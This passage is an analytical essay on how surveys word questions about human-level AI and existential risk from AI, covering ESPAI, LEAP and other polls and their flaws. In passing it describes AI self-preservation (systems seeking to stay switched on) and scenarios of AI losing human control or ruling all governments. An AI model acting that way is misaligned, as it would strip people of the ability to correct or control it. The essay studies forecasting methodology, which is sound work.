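Suppose a survey begins with "Will human-level AI exist by the end of 2040?" The writer has to settle five things before a clairvoyant could answer:

| Decision | One possible choice |
|---|---|
| Which tasks? | Week-long projects from jobs that people did entirely on computers in 2026 |
| How reliable? | At least 90 successes in 100 projects |
| At what cost? | No more than an experienced worker's pay for the same project |
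| Feasible or in use? | The system has to pass a test, but nobody has to employ it |
| Who judges? | Experienced workers who don't know whether a person or a machine did the work |

Choosing whole projects avoids the confusion about tasks. Feasibility is harder to handle than it looks. ESPAI's questions about single tasks call a task feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it within a year "if they chose to". A clairvoyant knows what the labs will do, but not necessarily what they could have done, so the question needs an event that she can observe:

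"By the end of 2040, will an AI system have passed this test? An independent panel picks 100 projects at random from jobs that people did entirely on computers in 2026. Each would take an experienced worker about a week. Without human help, the system completes at least 90 of them as well as such a worker would, and at no higher cost. Experienced workers judge the results without knowing who or what produced them."

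This version is much clearer but narrower. It leaves out physical work, and the answer is "no" if a capable system exists but nobody runs the test. A conditional question avoids the second problem because the writer can ask respondents to suppose that a system passes in 2035.

LEAP's question about whether most panelists will agree that AGI exists needs no test for AGI. A clairvoyant could answer it by knowing how the panelists will vote, whatever their reasons. But respondents have to predict how other people will apply the definition, as well as what AI will be able to do.

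### Definitions that respondents skim and terms they don't know

The rewritten question is about eight times as long as the original, and respondents may not read all of it. If some ESPAI respondents forecast adoption, they missed or ignored a four-word instruction. A writer should keep the details that respondents would otherwise get wrong in ways that would change their answers. To shorten the question about human-level AI for a survey of the general public, a writer could cut the blind judges before the week-long projects.

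Another option is to ask about something that respondents already understand. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, asked American adults and Anthropic staff how much of their own current work AI would be able to do by 2030. Over half of the staff expected it to be able to do at least 80%, compared with 5% of American workers. People know their own jobs, so the question needs no definition of AGI. But each respondent is judging a different job, and the answers can't be added up into a date for automating all work.

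The researchers also asked whether AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and 39% of American adults and 91% of staff expected it to. This question fails the clairvoyant test, even though it sounds concrete. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went partly to the developers of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Some respondents may think AI has already made such a discovery, while others may credit the people who developed the system.

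Technical terms are shorter than definitions, but many experts don't know them. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or professional experience in machine learning. For each of eight terms, he counted those who had never heard of it or had only heard of it:

| Term | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% |
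| Scalable oversight | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% |
| Machine learning algorithms | 0% |
| Logistic regression | 2% |
| Markov random fields | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimization | 43% |

The first four come from AI safety and the others from ordinary machine learning. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AI systems with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which can't be right if 37% knew at least a little about it. The sample was small, with a response rate of about 10%, and most of its few safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. Still, many respondents would clearly not understand a question that relies on such terms.

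Field found that the least concerned participants also knew the least about AI safety. If people who don't know a term skip the question, the remaining answers will therefore probably exaggerate the group's concern. This applies whether learning about AI safety concepts makes people worried or worried people read more about them. Field concludes that explaining the concepts would help people communicate about safety.

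Describing the idea is better, but a description can be too broad. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) described AI safety as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at doing what their operators intend. Respondents reported moderate familiarity with AI safety, and 68% wanted the field to have a higher priority. But someone who only wants fewer software faults would have given the same answer as someone who fears human extinction.

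Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They explained each key term when it first came up, so participants didn't have to remember a glossary. Their initial definition of AI that automates AI research required it to be able to replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. They loosened this to AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to building the most advanced models, to avoid leading participants towards one scenario. A good coding assistant might meet the looser definition. An interviewer can ask what a participant has in mind, but if a questionnaire used the same definition, respondents would answer about very different systems.

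### What counts as a current approach

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report in 2025 by a panel on the future of AI research. Of the 475 people who took its survey, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. The answer depends heavily on what counts as a current approach:

- training the same kind of language model with more data and computing power
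- also training it by trial and error, and letting it reason for longer before it answers
- also giving it tools, a lasting memory and other models to work with
- using any kind of neural network that learns from data

A researcher who expects AGI to come from neural networks with a new kind of memory should answer "unlikely" under the narrowest meaning and "likely" under the broadest. She could expect AGI within five years and still be among the 76%, so the result doesn't show that researchers think AGI is far off.

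Two other surveys asked similar questions. In Field's survey, 27% agreed that "existing ML paradigms can produce AGI", with AGI defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. In the Cybernews survey, 52.4% said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% that current methods are enough, and 26.2% that they might be. The samples and definitions differed, and Cybernews let people answer "might be", while someone in the AAAI survey with the same view could have chosen "unlikely". The difference between 76% in 2025 and 52% in 2026 therefore doesn't show that doubt about current methods fell.

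A clearer question would name the methods and a date: "Suppose that after 2026 companies add computing power and data but invent no new training methods. Will any of their systems pass the test described above by 2040?" Without a date, "current approaches" will by 2030 include whatever companies invent before then, so more people could agree that current approaches are enough even if nobody has changed their mind.

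### Definitions that go out of date

Other definitions change meaning less noticeably. HLMI has to outperform "human workers", and in 2016 few respondents would have imagined those workers using AI. Sacher and colleagues found that 26% of American adults who use AI at work say it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, as do 59% of Anthropic staff. Machines have a much harder standard to beat if respondents compare them with workers who get this help from AI. Adding "working without AI" to the definition would restore the comparison that respondents probably had in mind in 2016.

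Respondents may also misread a question about a milestone that AI has already reached. Grace and colleagues kept all the tasks from the 2016 survey, whether or not they thought AI could already do them. Of 18 tasks from that survey, 15 had later forecast dates in the 2022 and 2023 rounds than in 2016, even though the date for high-level machine intelligence had moved earlier. One possible reason is that people assume a question has a point, so a respondent who thinks machines can already do a task may decide that the researchers mean something harder and give a date for that. With an answer option such as "this is already feasible", respondents wouldn't have to look for a stricter meaning.

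Anyone who repeats a survey has to choose between fixing a bad question and keeping its answers comparable with earlier rounds. AI Impacts has mostly kept its questions, with small edits to the task descriptions. A new definition therefore can't explain the fall in the HLMI date from 2060 to 2042, but the flaws that make the gap between HLMI and FAOL so hard to explain have also remained through four rounds.

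A survey can change its wording and still track forecasts over time by giving the old and new wordings to random halves of the respondents in one round. Suppose the old wording produced a forecast of 2042 in the last round and 2039 in this one, while the new wording produced 2045. If the researchers had only asked the new question, they would have reported that experts now expect the AI three years later. The comparison shows that expectations moved three years earlier and that the new wording adds six years. Researchers shouldn't subtract those six years from every later forecast, because the effect of the wording may change as AI does. It is safer to keep asking a small random group the old question after the new one becomes the main question.

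## Wording the outcome: extinction, disempowerment, cause and date

A clairvoyant could say whether a system will pass a test by 2040, but to answer "Will it cause a catastrophe?" she would first have to ask what counts as a catastrophe, when AI counts as its cause, and how far ahead to look. ESPAI varied the cause and the date in a randomized comparison, and the average answers came out in an order that can't be right.

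### Three versions of one question

Late in the survey, each ESPAI respondent answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The general version asked for the probability of "future AI advances" causing this outcome. The control version replaced that phrase with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year version, which Grace and colleagues added in 2023, was the general version with a time limit.

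| Version | 2022: mean, median (respondents) | 2023: mean, median (respondents) |
|---|---|---|
| General | 15.7%, 5% (149) | 16.2%, 5% (1,321) |
| Control | 20.5%, 10% (162) | 19.4%, 10% (661) |
| 100-year | not asked | 14.4%, 5% (655) |

For the 2024 round, Portfolio gives a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10% for the general version, and a mean of 18.2% across all three versions (1,489 respondents). If half of the respondents saw the general version, as in 2023, the other two versions averaged about 18.1%. The control version may have been highest again, with the 100-year version lowering the average, but these figures can't confirm it.

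The 100-year version got lower answers than the version with no time limit, as it should, because a catastrophe within 100 years is also a catastrophe at some time. The difference of 1.8 points is small enough to be chance. Taken at face value, it means that respondents place nearly nine tenths of the risk (14.4 / 16.2) in the next century.

Naming a specific cause raised the mean answer, although it should have lowered it or left it unchanged. Extinction caused by human failure to control advanced AI is also caused by AI advances, because that failure can only happen once such AI exists. The general version, which asks about AI advances, also covers cases where nobody loses control, such as a terrorist using an obedient AI to design a virus. A respondent who puts the total risk at 10%, and thinks four tenths of it comes from misuse and war, should answer 10% to the general version and 6%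 to the control version. In 2023, the mean for the control version was 3.2 points higher than the mean for the general version.

With the standard deviations that Grace and colleagues report, 23 points for the general version and 26 for the control version, the standard error of that difference is

√(23² / 1,321 + 26² / 661) ≈ 1.19 points

so z is 3.2 / 1.19, or about 2.7. If the two wordings really drew the same average answer, a gap this large would appear in about 7 of every 1,000 such experiments. The 2022 gap was wider, at 4.8 points, but with so few respondents z was only about 1.8. The effect of the wording is probably larger than either gap, because respondents who think misuse or war adds to the risk should have given the control version a lower number, not merely an equal one.

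The medians make the difference look bigger than it is. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few percent of respondents change their answers. Across the three versions in 2023, the share of respondents who gave at least 10% ranged only from 41.2% to 51.4%. The same caution applies to the general version's median, which doubled between 2023 and 2024 while its mean rose by about two points.

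AI Impacts describes a median of at least 5% as robust across the different wordings. That is true, and it refutes the claim that AI researchers dismiss the danger. But it doesn't show how much of the danger comes from losing control and how much from misuse, since subtracting one average from the other gives a negative figure for misuse. Grace and colleagues wanted the versions to show both how worrying different scenarios are and how much wording matters. One comparison can't measure both, because a gap between two versions could come from the scenario or the wording.

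### Why the narrower outcome drew higher answers

Naming a cause can make an event easier to imagine. In a study published in 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group for the probability that a flood somewhere in North America that year would drown more than 1,000 people. They asked another group for the probability that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people. The typical answers were 2.2% for any such flood and 3.1% for one caused by the earthquake, although the first includes the second. Psychologists call this the conjunction effect, and Tversky and Kahneman also found it with a question about an invasion of Poland.

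Like the earthquake question, the control version gives respondents a way the catastrophe could happen. But the students who estimated the chance of a flood may not have thought of earthquakes, whereas AI researchers in late 2023 had almost certainly heard about loss of control and would probably have thought of it when answering the general version too. "Human inability to control" is also much less vivid than an earthquake.

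Another explanation is that some respondents took the inability as given and reported a conditional probability. The wording makes this easy because "inability" is a noun and nothing in the sentence marks it as uncertain. Gizmodo wrote in a caption to a chart of the results that some researchers saw a probability of 10% or more that people would be "unable to control AI systems causing human extinction". Here extinction is part of the description of the AI, and the uncertain event is whether humans can control it. The caption writer was not a respondent, but the error shows how easily a reader can mix up the parts of the question.

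This second explanation is only a hypothesis, since nobody seems to have tested it. A split-sample experiment could do so by adding two clearer wordings to the general and control versions:

- "What is the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI and that this causes human extinction?"
- "Suppose that humans lose control of advanced AI. What is the probability that this causes human extinction?"

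All four versions would need the same outcome, shortened here to extinction. The first of these asks plainly for the joint probability. If its answers are still higher than those to the general version, naming the cause is raising them. If they are lower, the original control wording is the more likely explanation.

The second shows how many people misread that wording. If the joint wording averages 12%, the conditional wording 30%, and the original control version 19.4% again, the original is about 41% of the way from the joint answer to the conditional one. This suggests that about four in ten respondents took the inability as given. That would be a high rate among people who review papers professionally, so both explanations may be partly right.

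The experiment would need about 950 respondents per wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3.2 points, assuming a standard deviation of 25 points. ESPAI's 2024 round had 1,489 answers across all three versions. Detecting a difference as large as the one between answers of 12% and 30% would take about 30 respondents per wording.

### Asking about the cause separately

A survey can first ask for the probability of the outcome from any AI cause, then ask respondents to divide that probability among the causes, with a question like Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's. This prevents any single cause from being rated more likely than the total.

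Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, separated the two in a similar way, though the respondents were 241 language models. He gave them ESPAI's general version word for word and also had them pick the most likely cause from a list of four. The models' average probability was 10.2%, and 88% of their answers named loss of control. (Their agreement is no sign of accuracy, since Kauk thinks they probably echo their training data, including published expert polls.)

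The 88% figure does not show that loss of control makes up 88% of the risk, because a respondent who divides the risk 40, 30, 20 and 10 among the four causes picks the same one as a respondent who divides it 97, 1, 1 and 1. Kauk's categories can also overlap. A race between AI companies may be the reason that one of them loses control, and he had to tell the models to choose the most important driver.

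The list of causes, with examples such as engineered viruses and deceptive AI, was in the same message as the probability question. Unlike ESPAI's respondents, the models therefore read the examples before giving a number. Spelling out causes can raise an estimate, so in a questionnaire for people, the probability question should come first, on its own page.

"Causing" needs a definition too. If a faulty AI warning system starts a nuclear war, some respondents will attribute the deaths to AI and others to nuclear weapons. By 2060 AI may be involved in almost any disaster, so involvement alone is too weak a test. A short instruction would settle most cases: "Count AI as the cause if the outcome would probably not have happened by then without it."

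### What counts as extinction or disempowerment

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines literal extinction as the point at which no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains, and distinguishes it from the collapse of civilisation and from the loss of a population large enough to reproduce. To cause extinction, an AI that destroyed every government and power grid would still need another way to kill the survivors.

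ESPAI's outcome is much wider, because it includes disempowerment that is "similarly permanent and severe". How much wider depends on the respondent:

| What happens | Extinction? | Similar disempowerment? |
|---|---|---|
| A virus kills all but 10,000 people, whose descendants rebuild over thousands of years | No | Severe, but perhaps not permanent |
| AI systems run the world for good, and people live comfortably under them | No | Permanent, but perhaps not severe |
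| One person uses AI to rule everyone else for good | No | Unclear, since a human still has the power |
| People prefer AI companions to families, and over 500 years the species dies out | Yes | No need to decide |

Suppose a respondent assigns a probability of 1% to extinction, 6% to comfortable rule by AI and 2% to a permanent dictator. Depending on which of these she counts, she could answer 1%, 3%, 7% or 9%. Two people with identical expectations could therefore give answers that differ ninefold. Respondents must also make a value judgement to interpret "similarly", and people disagree about values. When superforecasters worked through Carlsmith's premises, their median probability that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe was only 40%.

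Many reports of these results leave out disempowerment. Grace and colleagues themselves present them under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?" *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports the answer to the 100-year version as "a mean 14.4% extinction risk". According to Scientific American, headlines in January 2024 were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. ESPAI's data can't show how much of that 5% respondents assigned to extinction rather than disempowerment.

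Two questions would separate them:

1. What is the probability that, by the end of 2100, AI has caused the number of living people to fall below 5,000?
2. What is the probability that, by the end of 2100, at least 5,000 people are alive but AI systems control all governments and armies, and people can never take that control back?

The threshold of 5,000 comes from FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and it means respondents don't have to decide whether a few survivors in a bunker would count against extinction. The two outcomes can't both be true at the end of 2100, so their probabilities can be added. The second question covers rule by AI, whether people live comfortably or miserably under it, but not rule by a human dictator, which would need a separate question.

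### Comparisons and thresholds

A writer can compare the outcome with something familiar instead of defining it. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Of the respondents, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war".

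Some respondents objected that the comparison was too extreme and said they would have agreed with a milder one, so the other 64% include people who are seriously worried about AI. Nuclear war is also an imprecise measure, since estimates of its death toll range from hundreds of millions to billions. Respondents may interpret "plausible" differently too, with one accepting a 1% chance and another requiring 20%. A terrorist's virus might not count, even if AI helped design it, because a human decided to release it.

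A numerical threshold is easier to apply. According to *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, FRI asked its panel in spring 2026 about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. A clairvoyant could count the deaths but would still need a rule for deciding whether AI caused them.

The threshold has to suit the word attached to it. Saeri and colleagues gave more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses as examples of a catastrophic outcome. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, and a single bad hurricane can do $100 billion of damage, so a respondent could expect many such catastrophes without expecting any threat to human survival.

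NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* puts this result next to Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance that AI kills all humans, potentially within a decade. It says the experts also saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years without new safeguards. But the outcome in Hinton's estimate is thousands of times larger than the one in the experts'. The experts also gave a probability of at least 10% to each of 18 separate risks, not to AI catastrophe as a whole.

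### Outcomes that respondents name themselves

All of these questions supply the outcome, whereas an open question lets respondents name one. O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers about their concerns in their own words, and Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Responsible AI UK's article about the survey, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers its title question with "Our survey suggests not".

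The 3% figure doesn't show that researchers are unconcerned about existential risk, because people who can give only one main concern leave out all their others. The article says that 8.8% of researchers named misinformation and 7.1% the effect on jobs, but most researchers are plainly concerned about misinformation. In ESPAI's 2024 round, where respondents rated scenarios from a list, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern.

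The open answers do give some information about how researchers rank these concerns. In the same ESPAI round, 46% chose substantial or extreme concern for a powerful AI with badly set goals, a little over half the figure for false information. In the open answers, existential risk got about a third as many mentions as misinformation. Misinformation ranked higher in both formats, and by a wider margin when researchers had to think of the outcome themselves. The comparison is loose because the samples and scenarios differ. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues also had a response rate of only 4%, according to AI Impacts.

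Surveys of the public show a similar gap. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that campaigns on these dangers, asked Americans in spring 2023 to list three events that might cause human extinction within the next century. About 12% included AI. In 2024, according to NDTV, another of its surveys found that over half of Americans were concerned about existential threats from AI. Some opinions may have changed in between, but it is much easier to agree that a danger is worrying than to think of it unprompted.

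Closed questions get the highest numbers. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports a Yahoo News/YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults in October 2025, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity and 63% that it would become too advanced for humans to control. Since the question offered words instead of numbers, "somewhat likely" may mean 10% to one person and 60% to another. As the article reports it, the question also had no date and didn't define "destroy". The result shows that most Americans don't dismiss the idea, but it can't be converted into an average probability to compare with ESPAI's.

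The Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers used an even weaker outcome. Playtech reports that 30.4% found it very plausible, and 33.3% somewhat plausible, that a self-improving AI system would be a major risk to humanity within five years. Somebody who puts the chance of disaster at 1% can reasonably call that a major risk, and so find the statement very plausible. The statement may be true even if no disaster happens by 2031, so a respondent could know everything that will happen in those years and still not know what to answer.

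Open questions are useful for finding out what is on people's minds and which outcomes to put in a later questionnaire, but they don't measure how likely people think an outcome is. A closed question can do that if it defines the outcome and asks for a numerical probability.

### The estimates of September 2026

In September 2026 several researchers published estimates without a shared questionnaire to define the outcome. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", which gives a date but no probability. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, also cites Irving, who gave about 50% and no date, and Williams, who gave 70% in three years if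 there is no regulation or slowdown.

It is tempting to rank them as 10%, 50% and 70%. But one person could hold all three views at once. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that governments will regulate AI or slow it down:

| | Chance of this | Catastrophe within 3 years | Within 10 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation or slowdown | 10% | 70% | 80% | 95% |
| Regulation or slowdown | 90% | 1% | 4% | 45% |
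| Overall | | 7.9% | 11.6% | 50% |

A single researcher could truthfully tell one reporter that the risk is more than 10% within a decade, another that it is 50%, and a third that it is 70% in three years if nobody acts. So we can't tell which of the three researchers is most worried. Williams might expect regulation and feel fairly hopeful. Hubinger gave only a lower limit, and "more than 10%" could mean 60%.

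Converting answers from one time period to another afterwards requires an assumption about when the danger comes. If the risk were the same in every decade, a 10% chance per decade would mean a 65% chance over a century (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and ESPAI's 14.4% over 100 years would mean about 1.5% per decade. But hardly anyone who worries about AI thinks the risk is constant. Many expect it to be concentrated around the time when AI first outperforms people, so the conversion depends on when each respondent thinks that will be.

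Dates also change when forecasts are reported. In the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, the text correctly gives Hubinger's period as the next decade, but the summary at the top says "this decade", which shortens it from ten years to about four.

Other warnings from the same weeks leave out the number or change the outcome. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano's view that there is now "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". That outcome isn't necessarily extinction, despite the headline.

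Older estimates have the same defect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic" and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts both in a single list that runs from Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9% to Yann LeCun's less than 0.01%. It warns that the definition of "doom" varies, but readers will compare the numbers anyway. Separate columns for the outcome, the date and any condition would make the list much more useful, even if many cells stayed empty.

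### When a borrowed question stops being comparable

Researchers often borrow ESPAI's general version to compare their respondents with AI researchers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk that Nate Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026 about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. The median among ESPAI's 2023 respondents was 5%.

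People who go to hear such a talk don't represent any wider group, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys. Kestin and Soares also changed the question by adding "Assume that companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Their respondents were therefore told to assume little regulation, while ESPAI's respondents could allow for it. A reader commenting on Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, made the related point that some optimistic forecasts surely assume governments will ban or restrict the technology.

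It is hard to say how much the added sentence matters. Suppose that ESPAI's respondents and the Harvard audience had the same beliefs, and that AI is dangerous only if companies proceed unimpeded. If people saw a 32% chance (16.2 / 50.5) of companies proceeding unimpeded, the sentence alone would explain the whole gap between ESPAI's average of 16.2% and the Harvard audience's average of 50.5% before the talk. Neither supposition is likely to be true, but the calculation shows that the sentence could have a large effect.

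Kestin and Soares also asked people to choose one of seven ranges instead of writing a number. Somebody who would have written 5% had to choose "5–20%", which was counted as 12.5%. The ranges also explain why the median rose by 20 points during the event while the mean rose by only about six. The median moved up one range, but 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times.

Kestin and Soares acknowledge all of these differences, and their main result doesn't depend on ESPAI. The wording was the same before and after the talk, so it can't explain why 29 people raised their estimates and only six lowered them. They note that social pressure might, since everyone had just heard an argument for high numbers. They also copied one item exactly, the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared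 with 70% of American voters in July 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Something other than wording must explain those gaps, such as who answered, when, or in what setting.

The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet used a different outcome when it surveyed 50 researchers and experts. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, it asked about AI causing human extinction before 2050, or a comparably permanent and serious "loss of human control over the future". The earlier date should lower the answers compared with ESPAI's. The new phrase may raise them, because people who live comfortably under AI rule have lost control of the future, whether or not they are severely disempowered. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology gave between 60% and 80%. Those answers are very high, but we can't tell whether ESPAI's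 wording would have raised or lowered them, or by how much.

Giving a random half of the Harvard audience ESPAI's exact words would have measured the effect of the changes. With 129 respondents to the first survey and a standard deviation of about 30 points, a 15-point difference between the halves would probably have been detectable. Even this coarse test would have shown whether the added sentence and the ranges explain much of the 34-point gap.

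## Offering several scenarios to choose from

A survey can describe several possible futures and ask how likely each one is, instead of asking about only one. The answers then depend partly on which futures the writer lists.

FRI did this in 2025, in the first survey of its LEAP panel. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, each at some length. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reused the set for a study of the American economy. Some of the details were:

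| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI reviews the literature like a capable PhD student | Automated labs make rapid advances in solar cells | AI does years of research in months or days |
| Freelance software jobs | AI handles about half of those that take a person 8 hours | AI handles almost all of those that take 5 days | AI surpasses every freelancer |
| Robots | They unload dishwashers in some homes | They do the dishes as fast as people | They can help in any home or factory |

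The scenarios described what AI could do, whether or not anyone used it. A capability counted only if AI could do it about as reliably as a human professional and at no greater cost. FRI acknowledged that progress might be slow in some areas and fast in others, and asked panelists to judge the scenarios by overall fit.

FRI asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as "best matching the general level of AI progress". The experts' average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. FRI first published these figures as the chances of slow and rapid progress, which the question had not asked for.

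### A slowest scenario that isn't slow

The dispute began in November 2025 with a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (Bouchard, 2025). Bouchard objected that even the slow scenario described AI that was "either nearly AGI or AGI outright". Respondents who expected much less capable AI had no scenario that matched their view, and the list had no "none of these" option.

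Connacher Murphy, an author of the LEAP report, and Benjamin Tereick defended the question by pointing to the words "best matching". If AI stalled tomorrow, the world of 2030 would still resemble the slow scenario more than the other two, so panelists would choose "slow". Murphy stressed that forum posts by FRI's researchers are not official positions, and Tereick disclosed that he had recommended a major grant to FRI.

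The instruction gives every possible future an option. But respondents who expect AI to stall then give the same answer as those who expect everything in the slow scenario, so the survey can't distinguish them.

Bouchard also suspected that the options themselves shift people's expectations, and an experiment from 1985 makes this plausible. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked Germans how much television they watched a day. When the highest option was "more than two and a half hours", 16% chose it. When the lowest option was "up to two and a half hours" and the others went much higher, 38% reported watching more than two and a half hours. People seem to have taken the middle of the list as normal. LEAP's panelists may likewise have treated "moderate" as the usual expectation, although they know more about AI than most people know about their own viewing habits.

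Tereick replied that a large effect should have produced a mismatch with other LEAP questions that allowed very low forecasts. He didn't think there was one. Bouchard compared this to judging a drug from a trial without a control group. She is right that the effect could be measured only by giving a random half of the panel a second version of the question, but without that test she can't show that the effect was large either.

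Murphy conceded that the question covered only part of the range, and said this was a deliberate choice of brevity over completeness. Another LEAP question uses Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale", which ranks technologies by their impact on society. In spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will rank with electricity, a 24% chance that it will rank with agriculture, and an 11% chance that it will reach the top level, alongside the rise of humans. They gave the other 30% to lower levels. The scale includes low levels that people who expect little from AI can choose, but a very capable system that nobody uses would also score low.

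### One scenario, two starting points

Murphy also mentioned that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. Tereick considered most of its capabilities close to what AI could do in 2025. Bouchard noted that forecasters on the website Metaculus didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the scenario combines office work, where AI was already strong, with housework, where it wasn't.

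The disagreement makes the answers hard to interpret. "Slow" means five years with hardly any progress to someone who thinks the scenario has arrived, but a huge advance to someone who shares Bouchard's view.

Another commenter suggested defining slow progress as no significant improvement in AI since 2025, though perhaps wider use of it, and asking separately what AI can already do. Murphy answered that FRI had tested versions with a section on current capabilities, but that longer surveys make answers worse. That is a real drawback, but asking each panelist whether the slow scenario had already arrived would have taken seconds and shown what they meant by "slow".

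### A share of votes is not a probability

FRI made a clearer mistake in describing the results as probabilities. Suppose Gita is certain that 30% of panelists will choose "slow" in 2030, while Hugo thinks there is only a 51% chance that the share will be 30%. Both would naturally answer 30%, so the number doesn't show how sure they are. It isn't their probability of slow progress either. Gita may be certain that progress will be moderate and that 30% of panelists will still choose "slow" because they are hard to impress. Her probability of slow progress would then be zero.

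FRI asked about votes because no measurement in 2030 will settle which scenario came true, but anyone can count how many panelists chose each one. FRI can therefore score the forecasts and reward accurate ones, which Murphy said was the purpose of the design.

Under the right conditions, a predicted share can equal a probability. Bouchard imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. They will nearly all agree, so the true share will be close to 0% or 100%. She reasoned that someone who sees a 51% chance of an eruption should answer 100%, and someone who sees a 49% chance should answer 0%, and she didn't understand how anyone could turn such answers into probabilities. But the best answer depends on the scoring. If the penalty is the square of the error, the expected penalty for answering x is

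0.51 × (100 − x)² + 0.49 × x²

which is smallest when x is 51. If the penalty is simply the size of the error, the best answer is 100. A predicted share therefore equals the probability if forecasters face squared penalties, work out the best answer, and expect every panelist to recognise what happened.

Panelists who can't agree whether the slow scenario has already arrived are unlikely to be unanimous in 2030. Suppose a respondent expects 70% of them to pick the scenario that really fits best, with the rest divided equally between the other two. If her probability of a scenario is P, the average share she should expect for it is

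70% × P + 15% × (1 − P)

When a question asks what share of a panel will choose each of three scenarios, disagreement on the panel pulls every share towards a third. Unlikely scenarios therefore look likelier than the respondent thinks they are. For example, an answer of 23% for rapid progress can correspond to a probability of only 14.5%, and an answer of 28% for slow progress to 23.6%.

Murphy quickly agreed that the report should have kept the words "best matching", but at first defended calling the figures probabilities. By December 2, 2025, FRI had changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording corrects the description, but nobody knows which question the respondents answered. If FRI's researchers treated the figures as probabilities, some panelists probably did too, and one superforecaster later said he had.

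A question can also ask for the probability of a yes-or-no event that is decided by a vote. LEAP's 2026 question about whether most panelists will agree that AGI exists is one example. Karger and colleagues, whose survey opened a month before the dispute, likewise asked for the probability that each scenario will be an expert panel's most common choice. If Gita is certain that the votes will split 30%, 45% and 25%, she should answer 0%, 100% and 0%.

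Economists gave the rapid scenario an average of 14% on that question. This figure isn't comparable with LEAP's 23%, because both the questions and the respondents differ. A summary for general readers, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), describes the 14% as the chance of the scenario "materializing", which again leaves out the panel. The omission matters less here, because the panel's most common choice can be right even when many panelists disagree with it.

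### The pull towards equal shares

The number of options also affects the answers. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen argued in 2005 that people who divide probability among a list of events start by giving each an equal share, then adjust too little for what they know. They called the result "partition dependence", because the answers depend on how the writer divides the possibilities.

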